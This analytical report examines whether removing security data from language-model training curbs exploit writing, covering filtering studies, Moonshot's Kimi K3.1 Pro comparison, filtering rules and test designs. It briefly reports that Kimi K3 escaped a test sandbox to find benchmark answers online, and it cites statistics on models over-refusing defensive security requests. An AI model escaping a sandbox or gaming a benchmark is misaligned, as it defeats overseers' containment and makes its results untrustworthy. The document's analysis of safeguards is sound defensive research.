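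Fine-tuning on the removed viral proteins restored nearly all of the lost capability. The cost rose with model size but stayed below $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues did not test supplying viral data at the time of use, but they expect that filtering may work less well for protein models that can look up related sequences.

Only one of these projects removed security text. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models on web pages, general research papers and ordinary code, with or without small collections on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. As model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones at predicting text from the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general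 features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger ones also learn what is specific to a subject.

This is weak evidence about exploits. In that comparison the models kept virology, and the published trend averages the other three subjects, so it doesn't show the result for security alone. The security text consisted of research papers, and predicting the next word of a paper is very different from attacking a program. Roland and colleagues also warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate an unwanted ability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily, as exploit writing and programming do.

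They also tested filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels and the filter let that half through. The filtered models then predicted the removed subjects about as well as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training. With their main proposal, which directs each subject into a part of the model that the developer can switch off, the equivalent point was only 60%. Missing labels could be a serious problem in security, where exploit code turns up in bug reports, forum posts and software repositories.

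### How far the comparison with security holds

The open-book result probably carries over to exploits, because reading a supplied passage is a general ability. A model that can use a virology abstract should also be able to use a security advisory.

The results on neighbouring text are harder to apply to exploits. Many of the biology questions ask for laboratory findings, such as which mutations appeared in a particular flu experiment, and a model that has not read the paper cannot deduce them. By contrast, the facts that an exploit depends on are mostly in the software itself, and an agent can read the source code or run a copy. In 2008, Brumley and colleagues' system calculated attack inputs from patches without any training data. This is evidence that such facts can be derived, but not that a model without exploit training has the skill to turn them into a working exploit.

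Failed attempts also take longer to correct in biology. An agent can run an exploit, see it crash and try again within seconds, while an experiment with a virus takes days and requires a laboratory. In the web tests by Fan and colleagues, agents that learned from their failures made up for part of a missing description, but those agents used ordinary models. None of the filtered biology and medicine models could try something and see the result, so the argument that feedback could replace missing training data is untested.

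*Deep Ignorance* proposes that filtering should work for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, but fail for general tendencies such as toxic language, which need no special knowledge. To support this, the researchers tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose training data others had filtered for toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than an unfiltered model, and easier to corrupt with examples in the prompt.

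Exploit writing requires both precise knowledge and general programming skill. Relatively few documents explain a known technique for escaping V8's sandbox, for example, so a filter might remove that knowledge as effectively as it removed facts about viruses. A filter would leave general programming skill in place, and nobody knows how much of the work depends on each.

In one respect, filtering could do more in security than the comparison with biology suggests. The abstracts supplied to the biology models contained the whole answer, whereas an advisory leaves most of the work of building an exploit undone if the target has modern protections.

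The trend with model size is the least certain of these findings. Filtering for medicine, proteins and the mixture that included security became more effective as models grew, but the largest of those models had 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford say the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a forbidden subject from a few examples that slipped through the filter or came from a search tool. Results from models this small cannot show whether a much stronger one would need the missing exploits.

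## Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing security data and measuring exploit writing

In October 2026 Moonshot AI reported a test of security-data filtering on a model hundreds of times larger than the filtered biology and medicine models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot removed security data from the later stages of its training to make it less useful to hackers. Moonshot also trained a build with that data left in and tested both builds on exploit writing. The unfiltered build solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0%, a small drop that may amount to only two tasks.

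### What Moonshot removed

K3.1 Pro is built on Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 post-trained with much more reinforcement learning, run jointly across hundreds of subject areas. According to Moonshot's findings, as summarised in Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily as this training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to a number of security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security content scattered through the general data for mid-training, a late stage in which a model trains on selected data.

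Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса и тут же* (Antipov, 2026) reports that these tasks included ordinary programming and debugging, and that Moonshot says the model remained strong at such work.

It is unclear how much descriptive text Moonshot removed. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow over* (2026) refers to "cyber-related data", which would include most advisories. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) refers to material related to cyberattacks, which might not include them. Moonshot did not report separate results for descriptive and operational text, so a developer who wants to keep descriptive text and remove operational text can't tell from the scores which kind mattered.

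The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of removing text from the effect of removing practice. Practising an attack for a reward is quite different from reading an advisory or even an exploit. If losing the practice caused most of the drop, removing the text had little effect. To separate the two effects, Moonshot would have needed at least one more build with only one of the two removals.

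### The exploit test

Antipov reports that the tasks in Moonshot's internal test, xdev-bench-hard, reproduce real vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Node.js, the JavaScript engine JavaScriptCore, the mail server Exim and the graphics component VirGL. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must write an exploit that runs code of its choice in an isolated environment and retrieves a control string. A task counts as solved if any of up to three attempts succeeds, with no strict limit on time or on how much text the model generates. Maier adds that the vulnerabilities had been disclosed recently and that the usual protections were on.

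The table gives the scores Constantin reports. The last column shows how many tasks each model would have solved if the test had 21 tasks. The total of 21 is a guess, explained below.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

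These are working exploits, and the control string serves the same purpose as the secret in the Firefox test. But an agent might still get the string by cheating. Constantin notes that K3 escaped a test sandbox in August to look for a benchmark's answers online, so the reliability of the results depends a lot on how carefully Moonshot checked the successes.

The hint puts a model in much the same position as an attacker who has read an advisory for open-source software and has a copy of the code. But a hint could be as vague as the name of a component or as specific as a good CVE description. All the models had hints, so the scores don't show how well either build would have done without them.

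Antipov warns against applying the 81% to real attacks, because Moonshot prepared the tasks specially and gave the model the vulnerable code.

The 9.5-point difference may also partly reflect recall of particular vulnerabilities rather than skill at writing exploits. Because the vulnerabilities were recent, some of the removed text may have discussed them, and the unfiltered build could have drawn on an analysis or exploit that was missing from the released model's training data. An attacker could make up for that part of the difference by pasting the text into the prompt.

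### How large the effect was

The unfiltered build scored 57.2 percentage points higher than K3. Removing the security data lowered the score by 9.5 points, one sixth of that gain, so the released model still scored 47.7 points higher than K3. The same drop looks much larger when expressed as a failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%.

Antipov's account of the test doesn't give the number of tasks, but the scores suggest it was 21 or a multiple such as 42 or 63. All four scores are multiples of 1/21, rounded to one decimal place as percentages. If the test had fewer than 200 tasks and Moonshot counted each one as either solved or unsolved, a score of 33.3% requires the number of tasks to be divisible by three, and 85.7% requires it to be divisible by seven. This inference would fail if Moonshot had averaged the results of repeated runs.

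If there were 21 tasks, the filtered build solved two fewer than the unfiltered build, which is very weak evidence that filtering had any effect. Assuming both builds attempted the same tasks, only the tasks that one build solved and the other did not are informative. The evidence would be strongest if there were exactly two such tasks and the unfiltered build solved both. Even then, if filtering had no effect, either build would be equally likely to be the one that solved each task, so the same build would solve both half the time. With 42 tasks, the gap would be four and the equivalent probability 12.5%. With 63 tasks, the gap would be six and the probability about 3%.

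The improvement over K3 is much more certain. The released model solved ten more of the 21 tasks than K3 did, and chance would produce a gap that large at most about 3% of the time.

A best-of-three score can also understate a difference in reliability. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, a score of 90.5% would correspond to a 54% success rate on single attempts, 81.0% to 42%, and K3's score to 13%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these conversions are rough, but the two builds could be further apart on a single attempt than the published scores suggest. The released model may also have needed more time for each exploit, which the test did not penalise. In either case, the filter would have made exploits take more attempts or more time without preventing many of them.

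Finally, Moonshot compared only one build of each kind. Two training runs with identical data can produce somewhat different models, and that variation could easily explain a gap of two tasks.

### What K3 had already learned

Moonshot did not repeat K3's pretraining for K3.1 Pro, so the filter could affect only what the model learned afterwards. Any advisories, exploits and tutorials in K3's original training data had already shaped its weights. According to NVIDIA's page on K3, Moonshot's documentation does not disclose the pretraining datasets or how the company collected them, so outsiders cannot check how much security text the datasets contained.

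Some evidence suggests that K3 had learned a fair amount. Irregular tested K3 and found it particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack by adapting public exploit techniques to restricted environments. K3 also built its own tools and worked out why an attempt had failed. It had solved a third of Moonshot's exploit test before the new training, although it never managed to run its own code by exploiting the V8 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench.

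Earlier work on filtering therefore gives reason to expect a small effect. The filters that worked well in biology and medicine removed text from pretraining, and Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked much less well when it began partway through. Moonshot began filtering even later. Its result is a good reason to doubt that a developer can make an existing model safe by filtering only the data for its next round of training, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that has never seen an exploit.

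### Moonshot's explanation

Moonshot attributes most of the improvement to general skills. According to Antipov, the company believes that a model gets better at security tasks as it gets better at programming, finding bugs and carrying out long sequences of actions automatically, even when nobody trains it to hack. This is close to the hypothesis that a model can work out how to write exploits from ordinary code if it keeps trying long enough.

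Tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, fit this explanation fairly well. Franzen (2026) reports the company's results for K3 and K3.1 Pro in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership amid paid influencer*. The score rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent completes realistic tasks by running commands. It rose only from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and from 59% to 61% on SciCode, a scientific programming test. The new training seems to have greatly improved the model's ability to keep working on a task, run tools and correct its mistakes, while adding much less knowledge. Exploit writing improved by 48 points, closer to the 54-point gain on Terminal-Bench than to the gains on the other two tests.

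The same pattern has another possible explanation. K3 may have learned many exploitation techniques in pretraining but stopped too early, or made too many small mistakes, to use them. Ordinary reinforcement learning would then have made those techniques usable. Such an effect is plausible because Kang and colleagues got better exploit results from two other open-weight models without further training. K3.1 Pro's improvement would still have come from general skills, but a model with no operational text in its pretraining might improve much less.

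Moonshot's two builds can't separate these explanations because both started from K3. Separating them would take two models that differed in their pretraining.

The boundary between debugging and security is also hard to draw. Reproducing a crash, finding the memory error behind it and repairing the code is ordinary debugging, and a developer would want to keep such tasks in training. They are also practice for the first half of writing an exploit, so some of the apparent transfer from general coding may come from them. Maier's remark that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose is not quite accurate for the unfiltered build, since its reinforcement learning included security tasks.

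### Results from outside Moonshot

Artificial Analysis also ran security tests when the model launched, before the weights were available. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro scored 95% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, compared with 58% for K3, and 64% on the company's Cyber Index, compared with 41%. These results confirm that the released model is much better at security work than K3. They do not measure the filter's effect, because Artificial Analysis did not have the unfiltered build.

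The Cyber Index, an outside test, reversed Moonshot's ranking of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and the released K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash led by 4.7 points, or one task out of 21, while K3.1 Pro led by 64% to 57% on the Cyber Index. The two tests measure different things, so both rankings may be right, but the results don't clearly show which model is the weaker attacker.

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Outside researchers can now run the released model on benchmarks such as ExploitBench and test how quickly fine-tuning on exploits improves it, but they cannot repeat Moonshot's main comparison without the unfiltered build, or at least the data that Moonshot removed.

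### The release policy

Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne quotes it, rather than to remove hacking ability altogether. Maier reports that the company considers K3.1 Pro behind proprietary models that have been public for at least three months, and that it wants such capability to spread gradually. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams auditing old code that rarely gets a security review.

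The argument about defenders is reasonable. An organisation that cannot send its source code to an outside company can run an open-weight model on its own servers, and being able to exploit flaws helps it decide which to fix first. There is also a case for judging a release by what is already available, because withholding K3.1 Pro would deny attackers little if they can download a model that is just as good.

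But a relative standard sets no upper limit. Each time the best proprietary models improve, the policy allows more dangerous open weights a few months later. K3 solved 33.3% of Moonshot's test, and its successor solved 81.0% about three months later. Maier similarly objects that 81% is a high absolute figure for a model anyone can download.

Proprietary models are also an imperfect measure of what attackers can do, because their developers can block requests, watch for misuse and withdraw access. AsiaOne points out that the developer of an open-weight model loses much of this control once the files spread, and Constantin adds that nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. An attacker may therefore get more help from an open model than from a somewhat better proprietary one that refuses requests. Maier also objects that the crucial comparison with proprietary models relies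 on an internal test, so outsiders cannot check whether Moonshot followed its own rule.

Antipov notes that users might restore the lost ability by training the model further, and that nobody knows how hard this would be. Moonshot did not report any fine-tuning tests. The model's size is some obstacle. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision and 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, far too much for an ordinary home computer. Fine-tuning would also cost considerably more than the roughly $50 of computing that Maiwald and colleagues estimated for the small biology models. A well-funded group could rent the necessary servers, but it would have little reason to spend the money on recovering 9.5 points when the downloaded model already solves 81% of the tasks.

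## What different filtering rules would remove

Moonshot's two builds suggest that removing security data weakens exploit writing slightly, but they don't show which kinds of document accounted for the effect. A developer designing a filter has to decide whether to remove each kind. The choices are easier to compare on a small imagined corpus in which every document concerns the same vulnerability.

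### Seven documents about one vulnerability

Suppose an open-source file server shows previews of uploaded documents. The preview code trusts a length stated inside each file, so a malformed file can corrupt the server's memory. Modern protections are on, so an attacker still has a lot of work to do after the first crash. The corpus contains:

- a CVE record with one sentence on the component, the type of flaw and the affected versions
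- an advisory that tells administrators to upgrade, or to turn off previews until they can
- a patch that adds a length check, with a test file that crashes the old version
- a detection rule that raises an alert when a file's stated length exceeds its real size, or when the preview program starts a command shell
- an incident report on intruders who took over a company's server and copied its customer records, with an appendix of the commands they typed
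- a technical writeup that first explains the flaw and then goes step by step from memory corruption to control
- an exploit repository with a working exploit and a page of notes on affected versions and protection

| Document | Use to a defender | What it adds towards an exploit | Evidence on what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record | Checking whether a server is affected | Where to look | Several tests with and without it |
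| Advisory | Deciding how urgently to act | Little beyond the CVE record | One test on 15 vulnerabilities |
| Patch with test | Fixing the flaw and checking the fix | The trigger, and nearly a PoC | Tests on Linux, Firefox and Windows |
| Detection rule | Spotting an attack | What a malicious file looks like | None |
| Incident report | Recognising an intruder's later steps | What to do once inside | None |
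| Technical writeup | Judging how dangerous a crash is | The way from a crash to control | Indirect only |
| Exploit repository | Testing protections, recognising the tool | The finished attack | Tests with a public PoC |

The detection rule is hard to classify. Errata Security's team wrote its rule for the Blaster flaw from a proof of concept, and an attacker could do the reverse, because a file that triggers a precise rule is probably close to one that crashes the server. But the half of the rule that looks for a command shell reveals almost nothing about the flaw. Nobody seems to have tested how well models can work backwards from detection rules.

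The writeup contains the most reusable knowledge because its method for turning memory corruption into control may work on many other programs, while the length check matters only for this file server.

### What each rule leaves behind

The table shows how four filtering rules would change the corpus. The first three keep or discard whole documents, and the last cuts passages out of them.

| Document | Remove exploit code only | Also remove step-by-step writeups | Remove all text about attacks | Remove operational passages |
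|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record | Kept | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| Advisory | Kept | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| Patch with test | Kept | Kept | Probably kept | Patch kept, test doubtful |
| Detection rule | Kept | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| Incident report | Kept | Kept | Removed | Kept without the commands |
| Technical writeup | Kept | Removed | Removed | Explanation kept, steps removed |
| Exploit repository | Removed | Removed | Removed | Notes kept, code removed |

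**Removing exploit code only** would probably achieve the least. The writeup would still describe every step in prose, and a model that programs well might need little more. No published experiment has tested this rule alone. Moonshot probably removed more than code, but only from the later stages of training. The released model kept most of its improvement. A user could also paste the missing exploit into the prompt.

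Defenders would lose little from a filter that removes exploit code. An analyst who finds an unfamiliar script on a server could still ask the model what it does, since answering mostly requires reading code, but the model might not recognise the script as a known tool. The harder problem is finding all the exploit code. For example, the test file in the patch crashes the old server, but it sits in an ordinary software project. A filter strict enough to catch it would also remove many good examples of how to test a repair.

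**Removing step-by-step writeups as well** comes closest to giving developers a model that can recognize attacks but not carry them out. Whether it would work depends on how much exploitation skill a model gets from operational text, which is still unsettled.

A user could paste in the writeup of an old vulnerability. A new one may have no writeup yet, but the user could supply several about similar flaws. The effect of filtering depends heavily on whether a model can learn a technique from its prompt that was absent from its training data, and no security experiment has tested this. Zhao and colleagues' prompts included worked examples, but their models had ordinary training data. With open weights, the user can also fine-tune the model on exploits. O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, gives both prompting and fine-tuning as reasons why filtering alone cannot make open-weight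 models safe. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but not to keep working as models improve.

This rule would also deprive defenders of the first half of the writeup, which explains why the flaw is exploitable. An analyst needs that kind of explanation to decide whether a crash calls for an emergency update.

**Removing all text about attacks** would discard nearly everything defenders use but leave patches, from which agents can build PoCs and sometimes working exploits. A user could give the model the CVE record and advisory in seconds, and the model could probably use them unless the filter had also removed their vocabulary.

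This rule would harm recognition most, though nobody has measured by how much. Ovadia and colleagues found gains from adding mostly descriptive text to a finished model, which suggests that removing such text would do harm, but adding text later is different from never training on it.

The most direct figures on lost defensive help come from models that refuse requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (making a system harder to attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and none for log analysis. Filtering training data would probably affect different tasks. Models don't refuse log analysis because the requests don't sound like help with an attack, but a model that has never read about attacks may not know which log entries are suspicious. Help with hardening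 might suffer less, since much of the advice is ordinary system administration.

**Removing operational passages** looks best in theory. It keeps the writeup's explanation and the repository's notes, and it removes the intruders' commands, which the second rule leaves in the incident report. So far, the evidence that such fine-grained filtering works comes from Rathi and Radford's experiments on medical content.

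The remaining text could still help a model infer what the filter cut. The incident report would still say that the intruders corrupted memory, ran a command and copied a database. But reconstructing a missing exploitation technique from such hints is much harder than the inferences tested in *Connecting the Dots*. As under the other rules, a user could also supply the removed passages in the prompt.

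### Telling operational passages from the rest

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) tried to sort security text sentence by sentence. They used lists of terms to collect examples of practical attack text and of conceptual or defensive text. They then converted the sentences into numerical representations of their meaning, and scored every sentence in a collection of hazardous security documents by how much it resembled the practical examples rather than the others. At the threshold they chose, 34.9% of the sentences counted as practical.

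Their boundary does not quite match the one this rule needs. The terms for practical text include CVE identifiers, common C functions for handling memory, debuggers, and programs that record network traffic. The imagined CVE record, patch, detection rule and incident report could all contain such terms. A CVE number alone would not get a sentence removed, since the final score depends on meaning, but examples chosen with these terms would raise the scores of technical text in general. A developer would do better to start from passages that people had labelled as descriptive or operational.

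Lee and colleagues found that harmless and hazardous text were closer together in security than in biology. To keep their model from refusing harmless questions, they added 4,173 security documents and almost 3,000 harmless security questions to its training. Because of the same overlap, a filter based on similar scores would either keep some attack steps or delete some defensive advice.

The researchers kept the practical sentences but put a special marker before each one. They then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. On a hosted model, only the company running it can insert the marker in the right place. Anyone with the weights could insert it too, so the method protects only hosted models.

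Their reason for keeping the text is an argument against all four rules. In a biology experiment, they varied how much hazardous knowledge their models retained, and the models that retained more were better at refusing hazardous questions while answering harmless ones, though the correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 runs). Rathi and Radford cite two earlier studies in which it was harder to teach correct refusals to models trained on less unwanted text. Their own token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions, but refusing a whole subject is easier than refusing to write an exploit while still explaining the flaw behind it.

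### What developers have published

No developer appears to have published a rule that separates descriptive from operational security text, or measured how such a rule affects recognition. In 2025, Anthropic described a more general filter that scored each training document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. On a test of harmful knowledge, the filtered model scored 30.8%, compared with 33.7% without the filter. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's lead over guessing, with no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, code and prose. Changing the threshold trades safety against usefulness. Anthropic noted that some information is dual-use, and this is true of much security text.

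Anthropic has also tried to reduce a model's hacking ability directly. In its April 2026 announcement, in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company says it experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, but it doesn't describe the method. thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes the model's cyber ability as similar to Opus 4.6's, although the newer model was more capable overall. If the experiments caused this, it would be a modest success. But the model's low score on ExploitGym seemed to come from giving up early, which is easier to reverse than missing knowledge.

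### Restricting access instead

A developer can also control who uses a model instead of filtering its training data. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations and Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*, both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that the safeguards block some high-risk requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

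In August Anthropic added a middle level. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos 5 works in the background and the user receives only a result, such as an alert or a suggested patch. Customers can have it scan their own code, for example, but can't ask it for an exploit. Separately, vetted security teams can apply for weaker safeguards on other Claude models.

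For the imagined corpus, deciding by user and request which knowledge to release has a clear advantage over filtering, because the model can learn from all seven documents. The company can also correct a mistake in days, whereas a developer who has filtered too much may have to train the model again.

The results can still help an attacker. A scan returns the type of flaw, its severity and a suggested fix, which is roughly what an advisory and a patch contain. An attacker could scan a copy of an open-source program and give the results to another model. That model would still need to be capable of writing the exploit, and the attacker would need an enterprise account, so the risk is much lower than with direct access.

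Restricted access also depends on judging requests and customers well. Safeguards that misclassify requests produce the kind of refusals measured in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. In that paper, a classifier based on the meaning of a request predicted refusals fairly well, while one based on offensive-security terms and statements of authorisation did little better than chance. An honest defender may therefore gain little from rewording a request or explaining that the work is authorised. Axios points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A small hospital may have more trouble getting approval than a large security firm.

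None of this works for open weights, but Roland and colleagues' method could help because it stores each sensitive subject in a separate module. A developer could keep the security module for approved users and delete it before publishing the weights. In one experiment with 800-million-parameter models, they produced five versions of a model, each with different subjects available, with about a fifth of the computing needed to train five filtered models. Performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model. They tested only text prediction, so nobody knows whether deleting such a module would remove a model's ability to write exploits.

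Erasing the knowledge from a finished model would take even fewer resources, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of erasure methods, concludes that nobody can yet certify that these methods remove knowledge rather than hide it.

### Publishing less detail

Vendors and maintainers could also put less detail in the documents themselves. Shephard (2026), in *Public security analysis and LLM-assisted variant discovery*, found real vulnerabilities by using language models to search bug records, code reviews, commit messages and advisories. Detailed analysis of one flaw can reveal related flaws even after the original is fixed. Shephard suggested publishing a flaw's impact and how to fix it, but keeping deeper analysis in restricted channels.

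Help Net Security's *Cisco refines its risk-based vulnerability disclosure for the AI era* reports that Cisco may no longer publish separate advisories for some lower-risk flaws it finds internally. It will tell customers which releases contain security fixes and may publish details of the changes later. Cisco will keep publishing full details for critical flaws and for those that attackers are already exploiting or seem likely to exploit.

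Secrecy of this kind gives open-source software limited protection because the patch is public, and K-Repro still achieved most of its successes without the explanations. It may protect closed software more, but no test has measured how much. PentesterLab (2026) observes that AI has made it much cheaper to turn small pieces of public information into exploits, so even a shortened advisory may contain enough to build one.

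Others may also find the same flaw themselves. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Tarreau, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found with a language model, and to stop keeping such reports secret.

Vague advisories affect every administrator and everyone who writes detection rules, whereas a filter affects only one model. A commentary in SecurityWeek objects to a Broadcom scheme that gives paying customers earlier information about vulnerabilities, because well-funded attackers could subscribe too, while most users of the open-source software would remain uninformed. According to SC Media, skilled attackers can do without public proof-of-concept exploits, and unskilled ones run them without understanding them. Withholding runnable code is therefore easier to justify than withholding an explanation of what to fix, though cheap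 models may be narrowing the difference between skilled and unskilled attackers.

### A test for any filter

A developer could test each rule by training two models that differ only in the filter, replacing any text it removes with other text. The filter should apply from the start of pretraining through reinforcement learning, unlike Moonshot's.

The test should use many vulnerabilities, all made public after both models' knowledge cutoffs. If the unfiltered model solves 90% of the tasks and the filtered one 80%, which is roughly Moonshot's result, testers would need about 200 vulnerabilities per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If both models attempt the same vulnerabilities and mostly succeed on the same ones, 100 to 150 might be enough. The set should include both simple web flaws and memory errors, because a filter may work for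 one and fail for the other.

Each model would then attempt the same targets with the same tools, time and number of attempts, under four conditions:

1. Closed-book: the software and its source code, with no description and no internet access.
2. The CVE record and the advisory as well.
3. The patch as well.
4. Writeups and exploits for similar older vulnerabilities as well.

Earlier tests lack the last condition. If the filtered model fails with the patch but catches up when given old writeups, the filter has only made an attacker collect those writeups. If it still lags, the filter has removed something that is hard to restore through a prompt. Testers should also make models continue when they stop early, as Kang and colleagues did.

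An exploit should count only if it retrieves a newly generated secret from the vulnerable version, with normal protections on, and fails on the patched one. Testers should also record how far each failed attempt got, as ExploitBench does, because a filter might stop a model from taking control of the program without affecting its ability to cause a crash.

If a model's weights will be open, testers also need to measure how easily fine-tuning undoes the filter. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured this for medicine in *DETER*, using models of up to about 1 billion parameters. They counted how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model had to be fine-tuned on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did, using whichever training settings worked fastest for the attacker. Their largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

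A second defence added one step after every 50 ordinary training steps that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Restoring the largest model then took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as before. In security, the same step might also damage the model's ability to read an advisory, which is one more reason to test recognition separately.

Their measure would need to change for exploits, because *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the ability to predict text about a subject can be easier to restore than knowledge of the subject. A security test should fine-tune both models on increasing numbers of exploits for old vulnerabilities, then count how many working exploits each writes for new ones.

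The recognition test should use different material, such as server logs, network traffic, suspicious scripts and bug reports, with about as many harmless examples as attacks. Some of the attacks should be new. Models would classify each example as harmless or an attack, identify the type of attack, and recommend what to do first. Testers should count false alarms as well as missed attacks, and record refusals separately from wrong answers, since a developer can fix a refusal without retraining the model from scratch. They should also test each model both with and without the relevant advisory, because an analyst who doesn't yet know what is wrong cannot look up the right one.
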